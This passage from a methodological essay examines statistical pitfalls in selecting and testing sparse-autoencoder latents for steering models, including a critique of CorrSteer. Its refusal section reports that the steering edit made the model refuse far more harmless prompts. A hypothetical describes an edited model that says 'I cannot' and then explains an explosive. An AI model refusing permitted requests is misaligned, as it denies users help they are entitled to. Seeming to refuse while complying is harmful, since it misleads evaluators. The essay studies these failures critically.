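Circular selection inflated prediction performance most where the true relation was weakest. Attention problems were unpredictable in the correct analysis, but circular selection made them seem easier to predict than reasoning really was. Of the study's four datasets, the largest, with nearly 8,000 people, had the least inflation. Searching thousands of latents for a weak relation in a hundred rollouts is much more like predicting attention problems than predicting age.

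### Tuning on the evaluation score

Even if the latents were chosen on separate data, trying many values of K, layer or edit strength on the evaluation prompts inflates the best score. Suppose every setting has a true success rate of 60% and is tested on 200 prompts. Each score then has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the best of ten settings would typically score about 65%.

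Scores from settings tested on the same prompts tend to be correlated, which reduces the inflation. A correlation of 0.75 halves it, to about 2.7 points. But testing fifteen layers, five values of K and six strengths means comparing 450 combinations, which would nearly double the inflation again. This error could affect Morise's choice of steering strength.

Trial edits can exaggerate an edit's effect even more, because they compare whole latents. Suppose we edit 1,000 latents one at a time and collect one answer to each of 44 prompts. If every edit truly makes 5% of answers misaligned, the best latent will typically produce eight misaligned answers, or 18%. We can use that rate to decide which latents to test again, but it overstates the edit's effect on new prompts, where we should still expect 5%.

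*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* treats picking the best set on the test data as a milder error when the candidate sets come from training data alone. That makes sense, because a good score by luck is less likely among a few dozen settings than among thousands of features. The bias can still be large. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* examines the effect of trying ten classification methods on gene data and reporting only the best, and describes it as drastic.

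Interpretability researchers have many settings to choose from. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied seven choices in the search for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform a simple language task, using only options from published work. Of the 15,840 combinations tested, 7,561 produced a conclusion, and two of these conclusions picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behavior mainly in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones. The choice of evaluation metric had the largest influence. The study covers one model and one task and didn't involve SAE latents, but it suggests how much a researcher could change a result by choosing settings after seeing the scores.

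### Near-duplicates and shared trajectories

Two prompts can differ in wording without being independent samples. If one wording of a request is in the selection data and another is in the evaluation data, a latent that responds to the request's subject will seem to generalize.

Randomly splitting a rollout's time steps between selection and evaluation causes the same problem. If neighboring steps have a correlation of 0.98, each half of the rollout is nearly a copy of the other. Ten slowly changing noise latents that reach a combined correlation of 0.66 on the selection half will then score almost as high on the evaluation half, although their correlation on a new rollout would average zero.

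In Sharma's test of exact duplicates, copying 20% of the test cases into the training data raised the AUC by 1.52 points on average. The increase was 2.55 points for random forests, which can memorize individual cases, and 0.65 points for logistic regression. Duplicating people in Rosenblatt and colleagues' study had larger effects, as the table above shows. Relatives had a smaller effect than copies. In a dataset consisting only of twins, putting one twin in the training data and the other in the test data raised the correlations by only 0.02 to 0.04.

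### Training the autoencoder on evaluation inputs

An SAE trains on activations without behavior labels, so evaluation prompts in its training data can't reveal which latents go with the behavior. They may still improve the evaluation results a little, because the SAE could reconstruct those prompts unusually well or learn latents that fit them better than they fit new text.

Sharma's benchmark suggests that letting test data into preprocessing usually does little harm if the labels aren't used. Using the test data to put columns on a common scale changed the AUC by −0.01 points, and using them to fill in missing values changed it by −0.11 points. Neither change differed significantly from zero. But Sharma cautions against extending this result to all label-free processing, and cites theoretical work showing that such processing can bias results in either direction. Rosenblatt and colleagues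 found that adjusting for other variables on the combined training and test data biased the scores downward.

Scaling a column also requires only two numbers, while an SAE has far more parameters and can fit its training data much more closely. The risk is probably small for a language-model SAE trained on billions of tokens, because the evaluation prompts are a tiny share of them. It is greater for a robot controller's SAE, which may train on a few hundred rollouts from the same environments later used to test the edit.

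### One metric for choosing, training and scoring

A separate problem arises when researchers use the same metric to select latents, tune the edit and evaluate the result. Suppose they count an answer as a refusal if it contains "I cannot". They select latents that track this phrase, tune the edit until the phrase is common, and count it again on new prompts. The edited model might write "I cannot stress enough how important the right temperature is" and go on to explain how to make an explosive. The measured refusal rate would still be high on any number of new prompts, because the error comes from the metric rather than the sample of prompts.

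New samples can't solve this problem because it concerns what the metric means. In Das and colleagues' formation task, closely related measures played all three roles. The low error is good evidence that the robots kept the measured shape, but judging whether they flew well in other respects requires other measures, such as collision rates.

Explanation metrics have the same weakness. Mahale cites earlier work showing that someone can raise the scores on two of the study's four metrics without changing either the model's predictions or the explanation.

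### When poor selection lowers the score

Circular selection inflates a score only if the score comes from data that influenced the choice. Testing an edited network on the prompts used to select the latent is a borderline case, because the edited answers are new but the prompts are not. Suppose each of 16,384 latents fires on a random 10% of prompts, and 50 of the selection prompts show the behavior. The latent that fires on the largest number of those 50 will typically fire on 15. Ablating it would affect 30% of the prompts that show the behavior in the selection data, but only about 10% of such prompts in new data.

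Latents chosen by luck lose this advantage on fresh prompts. Editing ten noise latents gives no systematic improvement and may damage the network's other abilities, so a poor choice tends to lower the final score. When Cho and colleagues selected latents with shuffled labels, accuracy on the knowledge test was 6%, compared with 55% with the correct labels.

An improvement on fresh runs is therefore good evidence that an edit works, even if the method of choosing the latents was poor. Duan tested latents with low predicted side effects on texts not used to measure those effects, so luck in the original measurements can't explain why they did better. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise accept any selection rule, even one identical to the final test, as long as that test uses independent data and nobody returns to the selection after seeing any of the test results.

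## Keeping selection and evaluation apart

Someone who edits latents makes two rounds of choices before the final test. First they decide which latents track the behavior best, then how many of those to edit and how strongly. Each round needs its own data, and so does the test, which gives a three-part design:

1. *Rank.* Score all the latents on the first part.
2. *Tune.* Run the network with various edits on the second part, and fix K, the strength and anything else still undecided.
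3. *Test.* Run the finished edit on the third part once, along with the unedited network, and report the difference.

Ranking the latents and tuning K need separate data, because tuning K on the ranking data would favor adding latents that scored well only by luck.

The third part can be used only once. If the researcher sees a disappointing score and tries another edit strength, the third part has become tuning data, and the new edit needs to be tested on new data.

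Anyone who trains an SAE for the purpose should also set aside separate data for that training. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its text to train the SAEs, 20% to match latents to concepts and 20% to test ablations. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) used 4,000 images to train SAEs, 500 to make predictions and 500 to score them, then scored everything again on 500 fresh images. Li also fixed the pass mark before measuring the main results and marked every analysis added afterward with a dagger, so readers can tell which comparisons were planned.

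### What to keep on the same side of a split

Similar samples belong in the same part. For robots, each rollout should stay whole, and rollouts that share an obstacle layout should stay together. For prompts, the grouping depends on the intended claim. Splitting by template (the sentence frame into which a subject is inserted) tests whether the edit works on new wordings, while splitting by topic tests whether it works on new subjects.

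Testing on new templates and new topics at the same time uses up data quickly. Suppose 40 templates and 25 topics make 1,000 prompts. Setting aside 8 templates and 5 topics for the test leaves 32 × 20 = 640 prompts for selection and 8 × 5 = 40 for the test. The other 320 prompts can't be used for either, because each combines a template from one set with a topic from the other.

Error bars should also be computed by template. If prompts from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, 200 test prompts from eight templates may provide little more information than eight independent samples. Averaging the results within each template and computing the standard error from the eight averages avoids overstating the precision.

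### Nested cross-validation when data are few

With 50 rollouts, a three-part split leaves each part very small. Nested cross-validation lets every rollout serve in the test without influencing the edit that it tests. One version has an outer loop of five rounds:

1. Set aside 10 rollouts for the test, a different 10 in each round.
2. Divide the other 40 into four groups of 10. Rank latents on three groups and try each candidate setting on the fourth, then rotate until every group has had its turn.
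3. Choose the setting with the best average, and rank the latents again on all 40 rollouts.
4. Run the edited network from the starting conditions of the 10 rollouts set aside.

The final score is the average over the five rounds. With 12 settings, step 2 takes 12 × 40 = 480 edited rollouts per round, so the whole procedure takes 2,450, including the tests. This many rollouts is practical in most simulators but perhaps not on real robots.

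The five rounds may select different sets of latents, so their average score describes the selection procedure rather than any one set. The edit for actual use comes from running that procedure on all 50 rollouts. Any two rounds share 30 of their 40 selection rollouts, so the rounds are not independent, and the spread of the five scores is only a rough guide to how much a new study's result would differ.

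### CorrSteer, step by step

CorrSteer, the method of Cho and colleagues, combines correlation with trial edits and uses separate training, validation and test data. The main experiments use Gemma 2 2B with published SAEs for each layer. The method has five steps:

1. *Label.* Have the model answer the selection prompts and record whether each answer is correct. For harmful requests, a refusal counts as correct.
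2. *Score.* Correlate each latent's value on the generated tokens with the label, using the maximum when an answer has several tokens.
3. *Select.* Keep the latent with the highest positive correlation in each layer except the first, which gives up to 25 latents.
4. *Set the strength.* Use each latent's average value over the correct answers.
5. *Edit.* Add each decoder direction, multiplied by its strength, to the activation in its layer, beginning at the last token of the prompt.

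A smaller version edits only the latent with the highest correlation across all layers. A pruned version starts from the full set, steers with each latent alone on the validation prompts, and keeps those that improve on the unedited model. Using formulas to set K and the strengths leaves little to tune and less opportunity to overfit than a search over many settings.

The table gives the average and standard deviation in percent. The results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and for refusals on HarmBench cover five random seeds. The results for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, cover three seeds.

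| Version | MMLU | HarmBench refusals | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 52.2 ± 0.04 | 46.6 ± 2.8 | 54.4 ± 0.4 |
| One latent | 53.0 ± 0.5 | 46.6 ± 0.8 | 53.6 ± 0.7 |
| One latent per layer | 55.5 ± 0.6 | 73.8 ± 8.8 | 40.3 ± 24.4 |
| Pruned | 54.7 ± 1.2 | 66.1 ± 20.2 | 53.1 ± 0.7 |
| SpARE's mutual information | 55.0 ± 0.9 | 65.4 ± 14.3 | – |

Editing one latent per layer raised MMLU accuracy by 3.3 points and refusals by 27. The same method did badly on math on average, and its results varied greatly between seeds. Pruning prevented most of that damage, but the pruned edit still didn't improve on the unedited model. Selecting latents by correlation beat selecting them by mutual information on the other two tests, but by less than one standard deviation.

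On MMLU, the edit corrected an average of 697 wrong answers and made 182 right ones wrong. Fine-tuning the model's weights reached a similar accuracy, 55.8%, but corrected 1,616 answers and made 1,108 wrong. For someone who wants to leave the rest of the model's behavior alone, the smaller number of changed answers is a better argument for the edit than its accuracy.

### How much of the gain is answer format?

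Gemma 2 2B often loses marks on MMLU by answering with something other than A, B, C or D. Forcing it to choose one of the four letters, with no edit, raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%. The edit reached 56.3% on the same seed, so this restriction alone achieved 3.2 of the edit's 4.1-point gain. The edit's average over all five seeds, 55.5%, is almost the same as the forced-letter score.

The effect of format is even clearer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam with ten options per question. The edit raised accuracy from 14.0% to 17.6% when the model could write anything, but only from 30.3% to 31.0% when it had to choose a valid letter. On Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised accuracy on ordinary MMLU by just 0.3 points.

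Cho and colleagues tested the format explanation by dropping the latents in 11 layers whose descriptions mention punctuation, code or other formatting. The remaining 14, with descriptions such as medicine or mathematics, still reached 55.1%, or 89% of the full gain. But a description only summarizes the texts on which a latent fires, so adding the latent's decoder direction may still make a valid letter more likely. Running the reduced edit with forced letters would test the explanation more directly.

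Transfer between tasks also fits the format explanation. Latents chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on ambiguous social-bias questions, which are also multiple-choice, from 59.1% to 64.0%. Latents chosen on the bias questions themselves raised it only to 62.1%.

### More refusals, including the wrong ones

For HarmBench, Cho and colleagues varied the strength of the edit on one seed. They also counted how many of 169 safe prompts from XSTest the model refused. Many of these prompts use dangerous-sounding words in a harmless sense.

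| Strength | Harmful requests refused (%) | Safe requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 60.4 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The paper concludes that the edit is a targeted improvement in safety and doesn't make the model refuse indiscriminately. The table gives limited support for that. At normal strength, refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 points and refusals of safe ones by almost 20. The safe prompts are deliberately difficult, so the model probably refuses safe requests less often in ordinary use. Still, the edit seems to have made it more willing to refuse in general, and at strength 2 the model collapsed.

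The sweep didn't create circularity, because the formula had already set the strength to 1. The choice of maximum over mean pooling is more open to that concern, since Cho and colleagues justify it with benchmark results. It probably matters little, because the HarmBench difference reported earlier is far too large to come from choosing whichever of two options happened to score higher.

### What twelve validation prompts can decide

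CorrSteer splits the 400 HarmBench prompts into 27% for selection (108 prompts), 3% for validation (12) and 70% for testing (280). A refusal rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near 50%, that is about 3 percentage points on the test prompts and 14 on the validation prompts.

The pruned version uses those 12 prompts to judge up to 25 latents. Suppose a latent turns 10% of all answers into refusals and never does the reverse. There is a 0.9¹² = 0.28 chance that none of the 12 answers changes, so pruning discards this useful latent more than a quarter of the time. Now suppose a useless latent turns 10% of answers into refusals and another 10% from refusals into compliance. The probability that it adds more refusals than it removes on the 12 prompts is 0.37, so pruning would keep about nine out of 25 such latents.

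This may explain much of the 20-point spread in the pruned version's results. The seed determines how HarmBench is split into three parts, so the test prompts also change with each seed. But the unedited model's refusal rate varied by only 2.8 points across seeds, so the choice of test prompts accounts for very little of the spread. The version without pruning starts from the same latents and varied by 8.8 points. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, so these results don't prove that pruning adds variation, but we'd expect it to with 12 prompts.

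Assuming the seeds are independent, the 95% interval for the average refusal rate is roughly 63% to 85% without pruning and 41% to 91% with it. The interval without pruning is well above the unedited rate of 46.6%, but the interval with pruning includes it.

It would be better to divide the 400 prompts into 160 for selection, 100 for validation and 140 for the test. The standard error of the test would rise from 3.0 to 4.2 points, but the standard error in pruning would drop from 14.4 to 5.0. Nested cross-validation would let all 400 prompts contribute to the final score.

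### Two controls that damaged the model

Cho and colleagues ran two controls on MMLU. In one, they shuffled the labels of correct and incorrect answers and repeated the whole procedure, so that any correlation was accidental. In the other, they skipped the scoring and picked the same number of latents at random in each layer.

| Edit | Accuracy (%) | With forced letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 55.4 |
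| Latents chosen with shuffled labels | 6.2 | 28.6 |
| Random latents | 6.3 | 28.7 |

Guessing gets 25%, so both edits destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to answer, even when it had to choose a valid letter. Cho and colleagues take the results to confirm that selection by correlation is essential. The results do show that not every edit of this kind improves accuracy. But a control that wrecks the model is easy to beat, and beating it doesn't establish that the selected latents are better than others that would leave the model intact.

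The shuffled run is also puzzling. Only one layer had a latent with a positive correlation above the threshold, at 0.038. With 4,000 samples, the best of 16,384 latents should reach about 0.06 in each layer by chance. If the edit used only that one latent, then editing a single latent in one layer did as much damage as editing random latents in every layer.

Shuffled labels are more useful for checking the scores. Shuffling them 100 times and recording the highest correlation each time shows how strong a chance correlation can get, given the latents' overlaps and rare firing. Labels from the same rollout or template should move together in the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled data will have more independent samples than the real data, and the chance correlations will look too small.

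### Matching the control to the edit

Random latents can also be too weak a control. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ablated the 50 latents with the largest weights in a probe that recognizes actions in video, and accuracy fell from 19.1% to 16.3%. Ablating 50 random latents left it at 19.2%. Random latents are often inactive, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the selected latents are more important or just more active.

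A better control differs from the selected set only in its relation to the behavior. One way to build it is as follows:

1. For each selected latent, list others in the same layer that fire about as often and about as strongly.
2. Remove any that also track the behavior, and draw one of the rest at random.
3. Apply the same kind of edit to the drawn latents, and scale it until the average change to the activation has the same length.
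4. Repeat with new draws, and compare the selected set with the whole range of results.

The third step matters even when every decoder direction has length one. Ten such directions at right angles to each other add up to a vector of length √10, or about 3.2. If every pair instead has a cosine similarity of 0.3, the length is √(10 + 90 × 0.3), or about 6.1. Latents chosen for the same behavior are likely to point in similar directions, so at the same strength their edit could be nearly twice as large as the control's.

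The number of draws determines how convincing the comparison can be. With 19 control sets, a selected set that is no better than the controls still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all. The controls should also get the same tuning as the selected set. If researchers tried six strengths for the selected latents, they should try six for each control set, again on the second part of the data.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* tested SAE latents in small Pythia language models. It assigned each latent to the next token whose frequency rose most, relative to its usual rate, when the latent was active. It then selected the 150 latents with the largest rises in each of four SAEs. On separate text, it ablated each selected latent and tested whether this hurt predictions of the latent's token significantly more than other predictions. It matched each selected latent with up to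 three control latents from the same layer that fired about as often and as strongly but were associated with other tokens.

The test supported 45% of the 405 selected latents that had enough data, and 0.5% of the controls. The controls were matched for activity, so activity can't explain the difference, and the association therefore carried information about the effect of ablation. But more than half of the selected latents failed the test, even though all had been chosen for a strong association.

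A failure could also mean that the test misses real effects. The study checked this by ablating directions that, according to the gradient, should affect the chosen token. In the two SAEs for the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these directions but supported only 40% of the selected latents, so poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain most of the failures. In the larger model, the gradient directions often had the wrong effect, so they couldn't validate the test. Support rose to 65% when the study activated silent latents instead of ablating active ones, so the result depends on the kind of edit.

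Some latents make poor controls even when their firing rates match the tested latent's. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) excludes latents that are active on most inputs from its controls, because removing them harms the reconstruction in general. For edits that write a value into a latent, the paper uses the same value for the tested latent and the controls.

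### Limiting false discoveries

Before editing, a researcher may want to know how many of the listed latents truly track the behavior. A statistical test gives each latent a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the latent and the behavior were unrelated. Keeping every latent with a p-value below 0.05 would include about 819 of 16,384 unrelated latents.

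The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of false entries on the list. To hold this rate at q, it sorts the m latents by p-value, smallest first, and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most q × k/m. It then keeps the first k latents.

For example, if five latents have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.034, 0.038 and 0.6, and q is 0.05, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure keeps the first four latents, including the third, even though its p-value is above its limit of 0.03.

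The p-value limits are much stricter in a full SAE. With 16,384 latents and q at 0.1, if only one latent passes, its p-value must be at most 0.000006, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42 when there are 108 samples. If 200 latents pass, the limit for the one with the highest p-value is 0.0012.

The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions of a study, so the proportion of false entries in any particular list can exceed q. It holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but only if the p-values are correct. Treating neighboring time steps as independent makes the p-values much too small, so the guarantee no longer holds.

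With a lot of data, the list can instead fill up with latents whose relation to the behavior is real but negligible. In a million independent samples, for example, a correlation of only 0.005 is five standard deviations from zero. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2025) warns that any latent even slightly entangled with a true effect may test as significant, and proposes correcting for the effects already found before testing the remaining latents.

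*UNMASK* (2026), which looks for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers, applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to one half of the data. It keeps candidates that pass, occur often enough, and are strongly enough associated with a label, then tests them on the other half and drops those that fail. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* also uses Benjamini-Hochberg, within each task, to turn FDFI's scores into a list of candidates.

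### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test whether a latent helps predict the behavior once all the other latents are known, which is a stricter test than correlation. Each latent gets an artificial copy made without the labels. Swapping any set of latents with their copies must leave the joint distribution of latents and copies unchanged, so that the originals can be distinguished from the copies only by using the labels.

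Enkhbayar trained one L1-penalized classifier on 512 latents and their 512 copies, and compared the weights:

Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its copy|

For a latent that adds nothing, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many strongly positive ones arose by chance. The method keeps latents with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

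(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q at 0.1, this gave a threshold of 0.158 and a list of 129 latents. At most 11 latents had a W of −0.158 or less, because 12 would have made the ratio 13/129, just over 0.1. The selected latents fired on widely varying shares of the sentences, ranging from 5% to 74% among the top three.

The guarantee again applies to the average. Enkhbayar suggests researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the true share could be higher. The copies are also random, and the published list comes from a single seed, so another draw would probably change some entries.

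A more serious concern is that Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the latents. Real latents are never negative and many are usually exactly zero, so a normal copy of a latent that fires on 5% of sentences has a very different distribution from the original. The swapping condition then fails, and it's unclear how well the method still controls the error rate. Restricting the search to the 512 most active latents doesn't weaken error control, because that choice ignores the labels, but it can leave out rare latents that matter.

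### Tests that allow early stopping

Running an edited model takes a lot of compute, so researchers like to look at results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. With ordinary p-values, checking for p < 0.05 at ten evenly spaced points raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that *e-values* avoid the problem because they remain valid no matter when someone decides to stop. An e-value is like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the claim that an edit has no effect. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore evidence against the claim, no matter how often anyone has checked the results.

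In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera runs the model with and without ablating each latent and updates an e-value after each pair of runs. A variant of Benjamini-Hochberg called e-BH then keeps the false discovery rate to at most α, whatever the dependence between latents. Given m candidates, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k largest e-values are all at least m/(αk), and keeps those k latents.

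The method kept six of 89 candidates at α = 0.05 on a task where GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right name. To be kept, each of the six needed an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. On an artificial task with known answers, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

Knockoffs found none of the 89, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. In the rule that Enkhbayar uses, the numerator is always at least 1, so a list at a rate of 0.05 must contain either no latents or at least 20. If Khera used the same rule at the same rate, knockoffs could not have returned a list of six. The methods also differ in that knockoffs test for associations, while Khera's method tests for effects of ablation.

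Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, estimates the size of an effect instead of testing whether there is one. For any score between 0 and 1, a simple 95% interval from n runs extends on either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

with δ = 0.05. This is valid if the researcher fixes n in advance. To allow looking after every run, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²), so that the chances of error at all values of n add up to δ. With 280 test prompts, the margin grows from 8 to 17 percentage points.

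A method based on betting gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little. Asiaee tested it in GPT-2 small on groups of attention heads, which move information between tokens. After 2,000 runs, the margin was about 0.005, compared with 0.07 for the simple method. The improvement would be much smaller for a refusal rate near 50%, where yes-or-no answers vary the most.

The intervals allow testing to stop early, but Asiaee notes that they are too optimistic for the best of several candidates unless each candidate gets a smaller δ. For 100 candidates, each tested on a fixed 280 prompts, dividing δ by 100 widens the simple margin from 8 to 12 points. Testing only the finished edit on the third part of the data avoids this widening.

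| Method | Question about each latent or edit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Benjamini-Hochberg on correlations | Is the latent associated with the behavior? | Average share of false entries on the list |
| Knockoffs | Does the latent add to a prediction from the others? | The same |
| Khera's e-values | Does ablating the latent have an effect? | The same, whenever the test stops |
| Asiaee's intervals | How large is the average effect of this edit? | Chance that the interval ever misses the true value |

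The first two don't show what an edit will do, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. For example, CorrSteer's latents for HarmBench have correlations with refusal of 0.69 to 0.78, so they would easily pass the 0.42 limit for 108 samples. Yet their descriptions include semicolons, forms of the verb "to be" and references to food. Such latents may respond to the typical wording of a refusal that the model has already begun.

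The last two methods do test edits, but only the edits and prompts in the experiment. A latent that passes Khera's ablation test may be useless for steering, and the test doesn't cover ablating several latents together. Asiaee also points out that an interval doesn't show whether the metric measures the right thing.

### Repeating the work with retrained autoencoders

All these tests use a fixed SAE, but training starts from random weights, so a new seed produces different latents. Li measured how much this affects ablation in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two image encoders. For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs on the same activations, sampled 128 latents from each and matched every one to a latent in each of the other four, choosing the matches that made the decoder directions most similar overall.

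Li then ablated a latent and, separately, its match. If the first ablation changes the model's output by u and the second by v, the error is

ε = ‖v − u‖² / ‖u‖²

with both parts summed over the test images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder directions had stayed random. Retrained SAEs therefore share some latents by this test, but in the worst setting nearly nine out of ten ablations didn't transfer.

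Similar directions aren't enough, because two latents can add the same vector on different inputs. Li compares what the two latents add to the activation with

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, ρ the cosine similarity of their values across inputs, and r the ratio of the overall sizes of those values. With c at 0.96, ρ at 0.9 and r at 1, this error is 0.27, so the pair misses the 0.25 limit despite nearly parallel directions. This check needs no runs of the later layers, and it predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 1.3% of pairs or fewer in each setting. Li added it after seeing the main results, but it also beat a rule based on directions alone on a second sample of latents.

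A list of latent indices from one SAE depends partly on that training run. The edit may be more repeatable than the list, because a new SAE could have different latents that change the behavior equally well. Checking this requires training several SAEs, ranking latents and tuning the edit separately for each, and testing all the finished edits on the same held-out data. The reported uncertainty should include the variation between those scores.

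CorrSteer redraws the prompts for each of its five seeds but reuses the same published SAEs, so its results don't include variation from SAE training. Training five SAEs should be practical for a small robot controller but may not be for a large language model. In that case, repeating the selection with published SAEs of other sizes for the same layer is a partial check that takes less compute.
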